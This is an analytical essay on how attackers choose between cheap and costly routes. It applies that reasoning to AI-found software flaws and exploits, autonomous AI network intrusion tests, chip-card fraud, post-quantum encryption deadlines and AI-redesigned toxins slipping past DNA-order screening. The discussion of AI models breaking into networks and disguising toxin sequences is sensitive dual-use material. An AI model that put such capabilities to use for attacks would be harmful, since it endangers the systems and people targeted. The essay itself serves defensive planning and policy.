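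This changes how we should read the lack of recorded incidents involving adversarial examples, because two explanations fit it. If criminals don't use gradient attacks because they have cheaper ones, gradient attacks might appear once defenders deal with the cheaper ones. If criminals don't use them because fooling the model wouldn't make anyone money, gradient attacks will stay absent whatever defenders do.

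Herley's figures are also old. He listed ransomware as just one possible way to make money from a hijacked computer, and thought it worked best against people without good backups. Criminals have since built a large business on it by targeting organisations that can pay. This fits his principle, since criminals took up ransomware when it was profitable, but anyone who had used his list to decide which attacks to ignore would have wrongly ignored ransomware.

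### Attackers who want something other than money

Herley deliberately set aside attackers with motives other than money, but his paper includes a good example. Hackers spent several hours getting into a journalist's accounts and then wiped his devices. The journalist thought he was lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank, but Herley thought they would probably have been disappointed if they had tried. The attack was a poor way to make money, but it happened anyway. People who want attention or revenge are often finished once they get in, so they avoid the hardest and most expensive part of financial crime, which is turning access into money.

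Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group whose leader preached a coming apocalypse. In the early 1990s it spent years and a lot of money trying to make biological and chemical weapons, although guns and explosives were simpler ways to kill people. Its biological attacks caused no known deaths. In March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring many others.

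An analyst who ranked weapons by cost per death would have expected the group to choose differently. But its leaders seem to have wanted these particular weapons, partly because of the war they believed was coming. We can put this into the payoff rule by giving each route its own value to the attacker:

payoff of route i = pᵢVᵢ − cᵢ

An attacker can then still prefer a route that costs more and fails more often. Difficulty did affect which of the weapons it wanted Aum ended up using. It made more progress with chemical weapons than with biological ones, and it used a chemical weapon in Tokyo. But the difficulty of making these weapons didn't lead Aum to want ordinary ones instead.

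If V can vary, the rule can explain any choice after the fact, so it predicts a choice only when we know the attacker's aims beforehand. Outsiders are least likely to know the aims of a small, secretive group. A forecast based on cost can therefore be right about most attackers and still miss the few who want to kill the most people.

### AI changes the prices

Even an attacker who follows the payoff rule exactly will switch attacks when their costs change. Language models can cheaply do the reading, writing and research in an attack that used to require a person for each victim.

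Suppose a criminal can get into the occasional bank account by finding out the name of the victim's dog. The research costs him $10 of his time per victim, and one victim in 500 yields $1,000, so he takes in an average of $2 per victim and loses $8. If a language model does the same research for 50 cents, he makes $1.50 per victim, or $150,000 from 100,000 victims. A model could also read through stolen files to work out what their owner would pay to keep private. But it can't easily supply money mules, so if a shortage of mules limits the business, cheaper research may mostly give the criminal more passwords that he can't turn into cash.

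Risk models such as Murray and colleagues' treat these factors separately, because AI can greatly improve one while another still limits the total risk.

A public dispute in 2026 was about which part of an attack AI had made cheap. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They gave the model a program's source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. They started separate copies on different files, taking the most promising files first, and each copy ran the program to check whether a suspected flaw was real.

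A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues noted that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort replied for AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. He gave the code containing some of Anthropic's showcase flaws to small, cheap models, most of them free to download. All eight found a serious flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text). The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one of eight models worked out the whole problem. Fort concluded that the advantage lies in the system around the model, which chooses where to look and checks the answers. He argued that many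 adequate models searching everywhere would find more flaws than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

The main objection is that Fort had already told the models which code to examine. He acknowledged this and called his tests narrower than a search of a whole program. After a reader's challenge, he also ran six of the models three times each on a repaired version of the FreeBSD code. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time. Repaired code looks a lot like the flawed original, so this is a harder test than ordinary code would be. But almost all the code in a large program is sound, so even a modest rate of false alarms would make the real flaw hard to pick out.

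Two later tests had conflicting results. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks*, from another security company, reported that no model it tried found the flaw when given the whole file, and none found it reliably when given only the relevant function. The models found it consistently when the prompt described how the flaw worked, as Semgrep said AISLE's prompt had. AISLE's *System Over Model* then reported that a simple scanner using small models had repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look, along with new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. All three companies have something to sell, and the results depend heavily on the prompts and software around each model, so I think the disagreement about *finding* flaws is unresolved.

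Building exploits is a separate ability. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, written for Anthropic in May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) said it had worried them most. In one test, models received 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Mythos Preview gained full control of that component with 21 of them, and no other model did so with any of them under the same conditions. In the earlier Firefox test by Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's previous best model produced two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also treated exploit development separately and judged the model a major advance in it.

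Fort barely tested this. His small models reasoned sensibly about how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but he didn't have them build and run an attack, and he accepted that Mythos had taken a creative step that none of them reproduced. Finding flaws cheaply reduces the cost of only one part of an attack. If AISLE is right, an analyst shouldn't credit Mythos with making flaws easy to find, but could still credit it with making them easy to exploit.

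The difference matters most for flaws that are already public, because an attacker can find those for free. The skilled work of writing an exploit used to protect people who were slow to update. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported in June that Mythos Preview could do this work in hours instead of weeks. Many published flaws that weren't worth a criminal's time when an exploit took weeks to write may be worth it now.

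By December the UK's AI Security Institute had tested something closer to a complete attack. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no planted way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, and the quickest of its twelve runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

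By the break-even rule from the last section, almost any prize would justify an attack that costs $168 and is nearly certain to succeed. Real companies are harder targets than the simulation, which had no security staff watching. A setup error also gave the models a head start, and the institute had switched off the safeguards that users of the public version face. But even if these differences cut the chance of success to one in a hundred, the break-even prize would be only $16,800, which is little compared with what a company might pay to get its systems back. The criminal would also have to cover the costs of choosing a victim, getting hold of an unrestricted model and collecting the money, which may now exceed the cost of the attack itself. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not wait for evidence of such attacks before advising organisations to reassess their resilience now,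 advice reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

Criminals may not have to get around a company's safeguards for long, because they can run open-weight models without supervision. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported the AI Security Institute's finding that such models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. The institute cautioned that the finding doesn't predict whether open models will match more recent jumps, such as Mythos Preview's.

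So far, AI seems to have expanded criminals' options more than it has changed their behavior. net.wars' *The Sutton effect* describes a study by Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas, which found that writing software with AI had made little difference to the cybercrime business as yet. One possible reason is that the lower levels of that business were already heavily automated, and a criminal who rents a working tool gains little from an AI that could write another one.

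## What happens when the cheap route is closed?

A criminal with a method that works has little reason to learn a new one, but defenders are usually trying to block that method, just as the warehouse owner was likely to secure her side door.

Say she fits a steel frame, so that forcing the door costs a thief 30 instead of 5. His expected payoff drops from 15 to 0.2 × 100 − 30 = −10. Picking the front lock still pays 10, so all hundred thieves switch to that, and she can expect 30 thefts, up from 20. If the locksmith had kept his technique to himself, she could now expect none, because neither way in would be worth trying. His technique used to add no thefts and now adds 30, although neither it nor the lock has changed.

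The repair has left both her and the thieves worse off. Each thief now expects to gain 10 instead of 15. The thieves had avoided lock-picking because of its cost, and she had benefited because the crowbar fails more often. The switch to lock-picking is also abrupt. A frame that raised the cost of the side door to 9 would leave its payoff at 11, and no thief would switch. If the frame raised the cost to 11, they would all switch to the front door.

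This is *substitution*, in which attackers move to another route or target when a defender makes one harder. Criminologists call it displacement. The owner's bad result depends on every thief switching, and some may not want the televisions enough to pick the lock. A thief who values a theft at 50 gained 5 on average from using the old side door but would lose 5 on average by picking the lock, so he stays at home after the repair. If at least 34 of the hundred thieves give up, the rest commit fewer than 20 thefts and the repair has helped the owner.

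### Starting before the door closes

The owner could replace the front lock before she strengthens the side door, if she has time. Suppose the builder is coming in three years, and the lock is so unusual that a replacement takes four. If she orders it today, thieves will have one year in which the side door is strong and the old lock is still in place, compared with four years if she waits until the builder has finished.

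years of exposure = start of work + time the fix takes − date the cheap route closes

(A negative answer means no exposure.) If each of the hundred thieves tries once a year, a year of exposure means 30 thefts, so she can expect 120 if she waits and 30 if she starts now. She could also ask the builder to come a year later and accept 20 thefts through the side door that year instead of 30 through the front. She can do this only because she controls both repairs, but the people who fix one weakness in a computer system often have no say over the others.

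If the builder were coming in ten years, she could wait until year six and still have the new lock in time. Starting earlier would only protect her if he came early.

She may also doubt that he will come at all. Ordering the lock now prevents 90 thefts if he comes in year three and none if he never comes. If there is a 50% chance that he comes, ordering now prevents 45 thefts on average, and if the chance is 1%, it prevents about one. If ordering early costs her as much as 18 thefts would, she should do it when the chance is above 20%.

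The value of starting early on a fix for the other weakness depends on how likely the cheap route is to close, when it will close, and how long the fix takes. A weakness that takes years to repair deserves attention sooner than an equally bad one that takes an afternoon.

### Do attackers switch?

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined what happened to other kinds of terrorism. Using quarterly data on international attacks from 1968 to 1988, they estimated how the number of each kind of attack changed when a new policy began, allowing it to depend on earlier numbers of the other kinds. The detectors reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, assassinations and sieges with hostages increased. In the long run, fortifying embassies similarly reduced sieges but increased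 assassinations.

The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, an article about Enders's work, says other attacks replaced hijackings one for one, so the detectors did not change the total number of incidents. CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime policies, reports a pooled analysis of five studies of airport security. The analysis found about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect was not statistically significant.

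These figures count incidents, which can differ greatly in the harm they do. A hijacked airliner may carry two hundred people, while a kidnapping may involve only one. If one new attack replaced each prevented attack, the public could therefore have been much better off, or worse off if the new attacks killed more people.

Four of the five studies also used data from the same two decades, so together they provide weaker evidence than five studies of different periods would. Terrorism may have changed during those years for reasons unrelated to airports. A research summary from Public Safety Canada, a government department, reports that there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures.

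The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds a fixed code, so a criminal who copies the stripe can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, so the copied data is useless in shops that insist on the chip. But the chip doesn't protect online purchases in which the customer types in the card number. Sullivan reports in *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* that fraudsters soon moved to other weak points after France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom adopted chips.

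A briefing from the Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, describes the same pattern in many countries, where the rate of fraud on online and other remote purchases rose significantly right after the switch to chips. The rate is fraud divided by total spending, so growth in online shopping could not have raised it merely by adding purchases.

The United States switched to chip cards in 2015 and had no such surge. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, remote fraud on debit cards had risen from 14.3 cents per $100 in 2013 to 16.9 cents in 2015, before chips could have had much effect. It rose by less than 2 cents over the next two years. The briefing suggests two reasons. American cards kept their magnetic stripes and often needed no PIN, so criminals could still use copied and stolen cards in shops. By 2015, American banks and merchants also had better defences against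 remote fraud than other countries had when they adopted chips in the early 2000s.

More recent figures fit this explanation. In a later briefing for the same bank, Hayashi (2026) reports that in 2023 Australia lost 1 cent per $100 to fraud in person and 19.2 cents remotely. The European Economic Area lost 0.7 cents in person and 10.3 cents remotely. American debit cards on networks such as Visa and Mastercard still lost 14.2 cents in person. These figures show where opportunities for fraud remain, but a comparison from a single year can't show that fraudsters moved, since remote payments are easier to fake anyway.

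Chips also get credit for some improvements they didn't cause. According to Kansas City Fed (2013), some early chip cards still relied on fixed codes, and some large falls in fraud came from removing the magnetic stripe or improving checks on remote payments. A closed route also doesn't always stay closed. PINs are supposed to stop thieves from using lost and stolen cards, but Atlanta Fed (2019) reports that British losses from such cards rose from £44.2 million in 2010 to £92.5 million in 2017.

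Terrorists and card fraudsters are unusually persistent, and ordinary offenders seem less likely to switch to another target or crime when one is made harder. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* describes a 2009 review in which Guerette and Bowers examined 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Many of the evaluations allowed several checks for displacement, such as whether offenders had moved to other streets or to other crimes. Of more than 570 checks, 26% showed signs of displacement and 27% showed the opposite, a fall in crimes that the project had not targeted.

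In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd attribute this spillover to offenders' beliefs. Offenders are unsure how far the new risk extends, and they underestimate what a crime is now worth. A thief who hears about the steel frame may assume that the owner has replaced the front lock too.

Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the gains from a project with the crime it pushed into nearby areas. When crime moved, it usually cancelled only part of the gains.

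The 26% is the share of checks that found any sign of displacement, not the share of offenders who moved, so it doesn't mean that 26 of the owner's hundred thieves will switch. Almost half the checks looked for movement to other places. Only 49 looked for a change of method, which is the closest match to going from crowbar to lock pick, and 11 of those found signs of one. The Center adds that researchers may miss offenders who move to another police area or take up a crime that is harder to detect, such as internet fraud. Some of the displacement they miss could be in the card figures.

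### What makes substitution strong or weak

The Center names three influences: how motivated the offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and whether other opportunities are nearby. A career criminal will look for another way to make the same money, but someone who occasionally steals from the local supermarket won't cross town to steal after it improves its security. Even determined offenders need time to learn a new method, so crime may fall for a while before they return.

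After New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, and the Center reports no sign of a move to bank robbery. That is easy to believe, because robbing a bank takes different skills and much more nerve than robbing someone who has just withdrawn $50. Card fraudsters could switch much more easily, because a stolen card number that no longer worked in a shop could still buy the same sort of goods on a website.

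The same influences help to predict what will happen with a newly demonstrated attack. Few burglars know how to pick the owner's lock at first, so many might give up when the side door closes. If someone starts selling a cheap tool that opens the lock, burglars will no longer need that skill and more of them will switch. Full substitution is a reasonable assumption for professional criminals with a ready-made alternative, but usually too pessimistic for casual offenders.

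### An attack that matters before it is possible

Governments have started work on a weakness in encryption years before they expect anyone to exploit it. Most secure connections on the internet begin with two computers agreeing on a secret key over a line that others can tap. The usual methods, RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, depend on mathematical problems that have been too hard for ordinary computers at the key sizes in common use. A large enough quantum computer could solve them. *Post-quantum cryptography* replaces these methods with ones designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers.

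The cheap routes to any particular message tend to close on their own, so a quantum attack can add risk even where the reasoning in the static warehouse example implies that it adds none. A spy who wants to read a message today has cheaper options than building a quantum computer, such as stealing a password or bribing a clerk. But the spy can also record the encrypted message now and decrypt it when a quantum computer becomes available. By then the password will have changed and the clerk may have retired, but the recording will still be usable.

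Suppose a government needs its messages to stay secret for ten years, needs five years to change its encryption, and will face a quantum computer in twelve. A message sent in year 4 has to stay secret until year 14, so the machine arrives two years too soon. Everything sent with the old encryption from year 2 to year 5 is at risk, even though the government finishes changing seven years before the machine exists. Cryptographers write the condition for trouble as

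x + y > z

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the change takes, and z is the time until the attack works. Here 10 + 5 is greater than 12. If the machine came in year 8 instead, the spy could read every message he had recorded during the five-year change while it was still sensitive. He could do the same with messages from the two years before the work began, which no later repair can protect.

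The White House's executive order of 22 June, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), cites the risk that attackers will collect data now and decrypt it later as a reason to act. It sets deadlines for the federal government's most valuable and sensitive systems. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the earlier target for the whole government, set in 2022, was 2035. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) describes the separate rules for national security systems. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a three-phase timetable.

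| Systems | What has to happen | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases must use quantum-resistant methods | From 1 January 2027 | Otto |
| Most important US federal systems | New methods for agreeing keys | By 31 December 2030 | White House |
| Most important US federal systems | New digital signatures | By 31 December 2031 | White House |
| UK organisations | Identify what needs upgrading and make a plan | By 2028 | NCSC |
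| UK organisations | Carry out high-priority upgrades | 2028 to 2031 | NCSC |
| UK organisations | Finish all systems, services and products | By 2035 | NCSC |

The American order schedules keys a year before signatures. That makes sense whatever the drafters' reasons, because recording traffic now and breaking it later threatens only secrecy. Someone who learns to forge signatures in 2035 can't use that ability to break into a computer in 2027.

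Replacing encryption takes so long partly because it is built into software, network standards and hardware that many different organisations maintain. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) lists the older standards that must be replaced and the new ones that products will need. Some equipment can't be changed at all. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that some of what agencies buy today may be impossible to secure later. Such a device remains a risk until its owner can afford to discard it.

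The date of the attack became less certain in December 2026. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA notice that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The notice also states as fact that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards. US agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, but z may now depend on advances in mathematics as well as on quantum hardware.

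In the same week, Anthropic published a result that weakens the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards, ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The result is not a practical break, and Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the British agency advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables.

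That seems right to me, since the old methods have the more serious known weakness. But an organisation that spends five years changing its encryption might have to change it again. Otto quotes Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor, who recommends "crypto-agility", meaning that an organisation knows where it uses encryption and can replace it without disrupting the business. This shortens the next change, which makes y smaller in the inequality.

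### Can an imagined future justify anything?

A sceptic could object that, by this reasoning, almost any far-fetched attack would matter if defenders had stopped all the easier ones. Someone could show the warehouse owner how to tunnel in under the floor and argue that the tunnel matters even though the broken side door is an easier way in. She might one day repair the door, replace the lock, bar the windows and reinforce the roof, and then the tunnel would be the best way in. But she can't prepare for every attack that might become attractive one day, and neither can people who defend computer networks or screen DNA orders.

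The reply is that a closure counts only if it is planned, likely or already under way. The front lock matters because only the side door has to close, and the owner has booked a builder to do it. The tunnel would matter only if every easier way in closed. If there are five, each with an independent one-in-five chance of closing within ten years, the chance that all five close is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. The chances wouldn't be independent if the owner were planning to rebuild the whole warehouse, but she could then point to those plans as evidence that the easier routes would close.

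Anyone who wants money for work on a dominated route should therefore be able to say which cheaper route will close, who is closing it and roughly when. Sullivan could do this in 2013 because American banks had announced that they would introduce chip cards and three other countries had already done so. He warned that the types of fraud would shift. The expected surge in remote fraud didn't follow, partly because the old route stayed open longer than the announcement implied and partly because the defences were ready. Even a good case for funding therefore rests on a forecast, and the owner should discount it for the chance that it is wrong.

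Post-quantum cryptography passes this test in a slightly different way. Nobody knows when a large quantum computer will exist, and outsiders can't tell how much data foreign governments have stored. But the first step of the attack is only to record encrypted data, which the NSA believes adversaries are already doing, and replacing the vulnerable encryption will take years even if everyone starts today. Someone who accepts all of this but thinks the computer is thirty years away could still reasonably want to spend less on protecting messages that will be worthless in five years.

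The easiest preparations are worthwhile over a wide range of forecasts. The executive order gave each agency 30 days to name someone to lead the work, and Britain's first phase is to find out what needs upgrading. The warehouse owner can do something similar while she waits to hear from the builder. If measuring the front door and getting a quote takes a year off the four-year order, she is exposed for one year less, even if she doesn't buy the lock until the builder has finished.

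## Did it matter that AI-designed sequences could pass DNA order checks?

In October 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI could rewrite the gene for a toxin so that companies selling DNA would not recognise it. Many of these companies checked their orders, but some didn't, so a buyer with bad intentions already had an easier option than using AI, which was to order from a company that didn't check.

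### What DNA companies check

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually tells a cell how to build a protein. Biologists used to copy genes out of living things, but they can now order a sequence online, and a company will make the DNA and mail it to them. The industry calls this *nucleic acid synthesis*, a term that also covers making RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. Some laboratories have their own machine for making DNA, called a benchtop synthesizer.

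In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) trace concern about misuse to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. By the mid-2000s, private developers had written software for checking orders that DNA companies could choose to use. Some of these companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to agree on voluntary safeguards.

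Companies that screen DNA orders use software to compare the requested DNA with *sequences of concern*, stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They also check that the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the DNA. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) lists further duties under the 2024 US framework, including keeping records and reporting suspicious orders.

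Checking customers is the expensive part of screening DNA orders, since free software can check the sequences. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, cites a study in which checking each customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI.

Most DNA screening software looks for similarity to known threats, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University explained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*. But what a protein does depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into much the same shape. AI design tools are good at finding these sequences, which helps people develop medicines. The Microsoft researchers compared this to paraphrasing, where the words change but the meaning is meant to stay the same.

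### What the study found

In a small first test, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft worked with the biochemist David Baker to produce alternative versions of ricin, a plant toxin, and submitted them to four DNA companies, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025). Nearly all the versions passed the companies' checks. *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page about the work, dates the internal report to 27 October 2023.

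The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* almost two years later. Its authors included people from DNA manufacturers and organisations that write screening software. They used freely available AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the sequences through four screening tools.

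The tools differed a good deal. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper, reported that not all of them could reliably detect the redesigned sequences. After the developers updated their software, the tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that were more likely, according to computer predictions, to work like the originals.

That leaves about 3% of the more worrying variants undetected. The figure is an average over the tools, so a company with a weaker tool would miss more. It also excludes variants predicted to be less likely to work, and those predictions can be wrong in either direction.

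The study measured how well software recognises these designs. Nobody made any of the proteins, so it did not show that they are dangerous. Krasnogor pointed out that turning a sequence into a useful amount of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and that some of the designs may be impossible to make in quantity. He still thought the risk was serious, because AI may make those later steps easier too.

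In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team led by NIST, then tested whether redesigned proteins still worked, using harmless proteins as stand-ins. They found that a redesigned protein could have almost the right predicted shape and still not do its job. They concluded that current tools could not reliably redesign a protein to escape detection and keep working. Testing the redesigned proteins also took a lot of time, skill and money.

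An attacker needs a sequence that both passes screening and still works. A variant that closely resembles the original will probably work, but the screening software will probably recognise it. Further changes make it harder to recognise but also more likely to fail. Tests on stand-ins for the toxins can't prove that every toxin behaves this way, but they suggest that a count of undetected sequences exaggerates the danger.

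### Why would anyone bother?

In 2025 no country had a law in force requiring every DNA company to screen its orders. The American framework applied only to buyers with federal research money. A presidential order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace it, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. ARI's policy report *Competitive Compliance* (2026) gives an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened.

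MIT researchers tested DNA suppliers and reported that many shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks. IFP says that other experts hotly disputed the method, but that several unpublished studies, done with help from industry and government, support the general finding.

There is a strong argument that the Microsoft result added little or no risk. Someone who could order from a company that didn't screen had no need to disguise a sequence, and disguising it might have ruined the protein. For the same reason, IFP wants more people to work on getting companies to screen before they work on AI evasion.

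There is less evidence about what attackers do here than for phishing or card fraud. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. The argument therefore relies on what a sensible attacker would choose, but Aum Shinrikyo showed that people who seek such weapons can have unusual preferences.

### How the answer changes as screening spreads

The easier option was likely to become less available, and a made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a buyer can't tell which companies screen orders, so he picks one at random and orders once. Companies that screen stop 95% of orders for the original gene. They stop only 50% of orders for the redesigned gene before the software update, and 97% after it. The original protein always works, and the redesigned one works half the time.

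| Companies that screen | Original gene succeeds | Redesigned gene succeeds, before update | Redesigned gene succeeds, after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72% | 43% | 35% |
| 80% | 24% | 30% | 11% |
| 100% | 5% | 25% | 1.5% |

When 30% of companies screen orders, the buyer is more likely to succeed with the original gene, so the AI technique adds no risk. The redesigned gene becomes the better choice once about 71% of companies screen. If they all screen, it raises his chance of success from 5% to 25%. With the update, the redesigned gene is the worse choice however many companies screen.

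This result depends on the buyer not knowing which companies screen orders. If he could identify one that didn't, he would order the original gene there and succeed every time. The redesign would then add no risk until every company screened.

IFP thinks this weakest-link view is too pessimistic. It compares DNA screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars to avoid. Someone who orders dangerous DNA without knowing whether the company screens orders likewise risks a visit from the police.

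IFP worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande to model buyers who may give up, choose a company that screens, or try again after a refusal. Raising the share of companies that screen from 10% to 20% had almost no benefit, but the benefits grew quickly once the share passed 50–60%. IFP therefore aims for more than 80% of companies to screen. The model is better evidence for the general pattern than for the exact percentages, because there are no known attacks to compare it with.

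A second part of the reply is that the software fix was available quickly, but that is also a reason to wait. Under the lead-time rule from the last section, defenders can leave a weakness until later if it takes little time to repair. If updating the software took only months, the developers could have waited until governments announced a date for compulsory screening.

But they could have waited only if they knew about the flaw, and nobody knew how hard it would be to fix until they tried. Almost two years passed between the internal report and publication, with the updates somewhere in between. If the process had started in November 2026, when the United States announced its new policy, it would have ended about a year after that policy takes full effect.

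The update may also be temporary. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, found that the updated software held up well in a harder test, but they expect better design tools to defeat it eventually. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes software that would predict what a sequence does, regardless of what it resembles, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. This is still a research programme. Early warning is more useful for a replacement that takes years to develop than for an update that takes months, and I think this was the best reason to look for the flaw in 2023.

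### Did the easier option start to close?

People were interested in compulsory screening before the *Science* paper, so the paper doesn't deserve credit for everything that followed. But later events show whether its authors were right to prepare for a world with more screening.

On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. It would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to people in the United States, no matter who funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules. Companies would face audits and surprise tests, and could have to pay up to $750,000 in damages for breaking the main requirements. The bill would also require NIST to research software that predicts function from sequence.

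In June, the signatories of an open letter asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Nobel laureates, and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, one of the two think tanks that organised the letter. In the full text, reprinted by the biotechnology news outlet GEN (2026), the signatories call the evidence on AI's present danger "genuinely mixed" and argue that screening is worthwhile whatever one thinks of AI.

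The manufacturers have a commercial reason to support a law requiring screening. A company that screens pays for checks that its competitors can skip, and a law would remove that advantage.

The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations, says that companies could previously vouch for themselves, but NIST will now set standards and test the screening services. Suppliers must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

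The requirements are phased in and take full effect in October 2027. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative welcomes the penalties, which include loss of funding and a ban of up to five years on receiving more. It also welcomes a rule that new benchtop machines must refuse jobs that a verified screening service hasn't authorised. Its main criticism is that private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone.

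In a 2024 WIRED report, transcribed by Podchaser, Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins estimated that federally funded organisations made up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. That share is a poor guide to how many attackers would face screening, because a person planning an attack can use private money and choose a supplier that has no federally funded customers. Such a supplier has little reason to pay for screening.

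The rule could still affect orders it doesn't cover. A supplier that screens orders from federal customers may find it simpler to screen all orders. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep access to American buyers. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had started using a better screening tool because customers wanted to qualify for US grants, though this is only one anecdote.

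The policy also creates a public list of certified suppliers, which buyers need in order to comply. IFP had warned in June that publishing a list of companies that screen would show attackers which ones to avoid. The list makes the table's assumption that a buyer has to choose at random less realistic, although a company missing from the list may still screen.

Other criticisms of the new US rules on synthetic DNA are broader. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, Wang (2026) quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who calls the rules real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks some important wording is vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the rules leave older benchtop machines in use and don't cover ways of altering pathogens that don't start with synthetic DNA. She wants more spending on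 vaccines and hospitals, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

Congress has not yet filled the gaps. The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee in January. PolicySoup's legislation-tracking page *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a related House bill, introduced on 31 August, as still in committee. In mid-November the Nuclear Threat Initiative was urging the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so a member will have to reintroduce the legislation.

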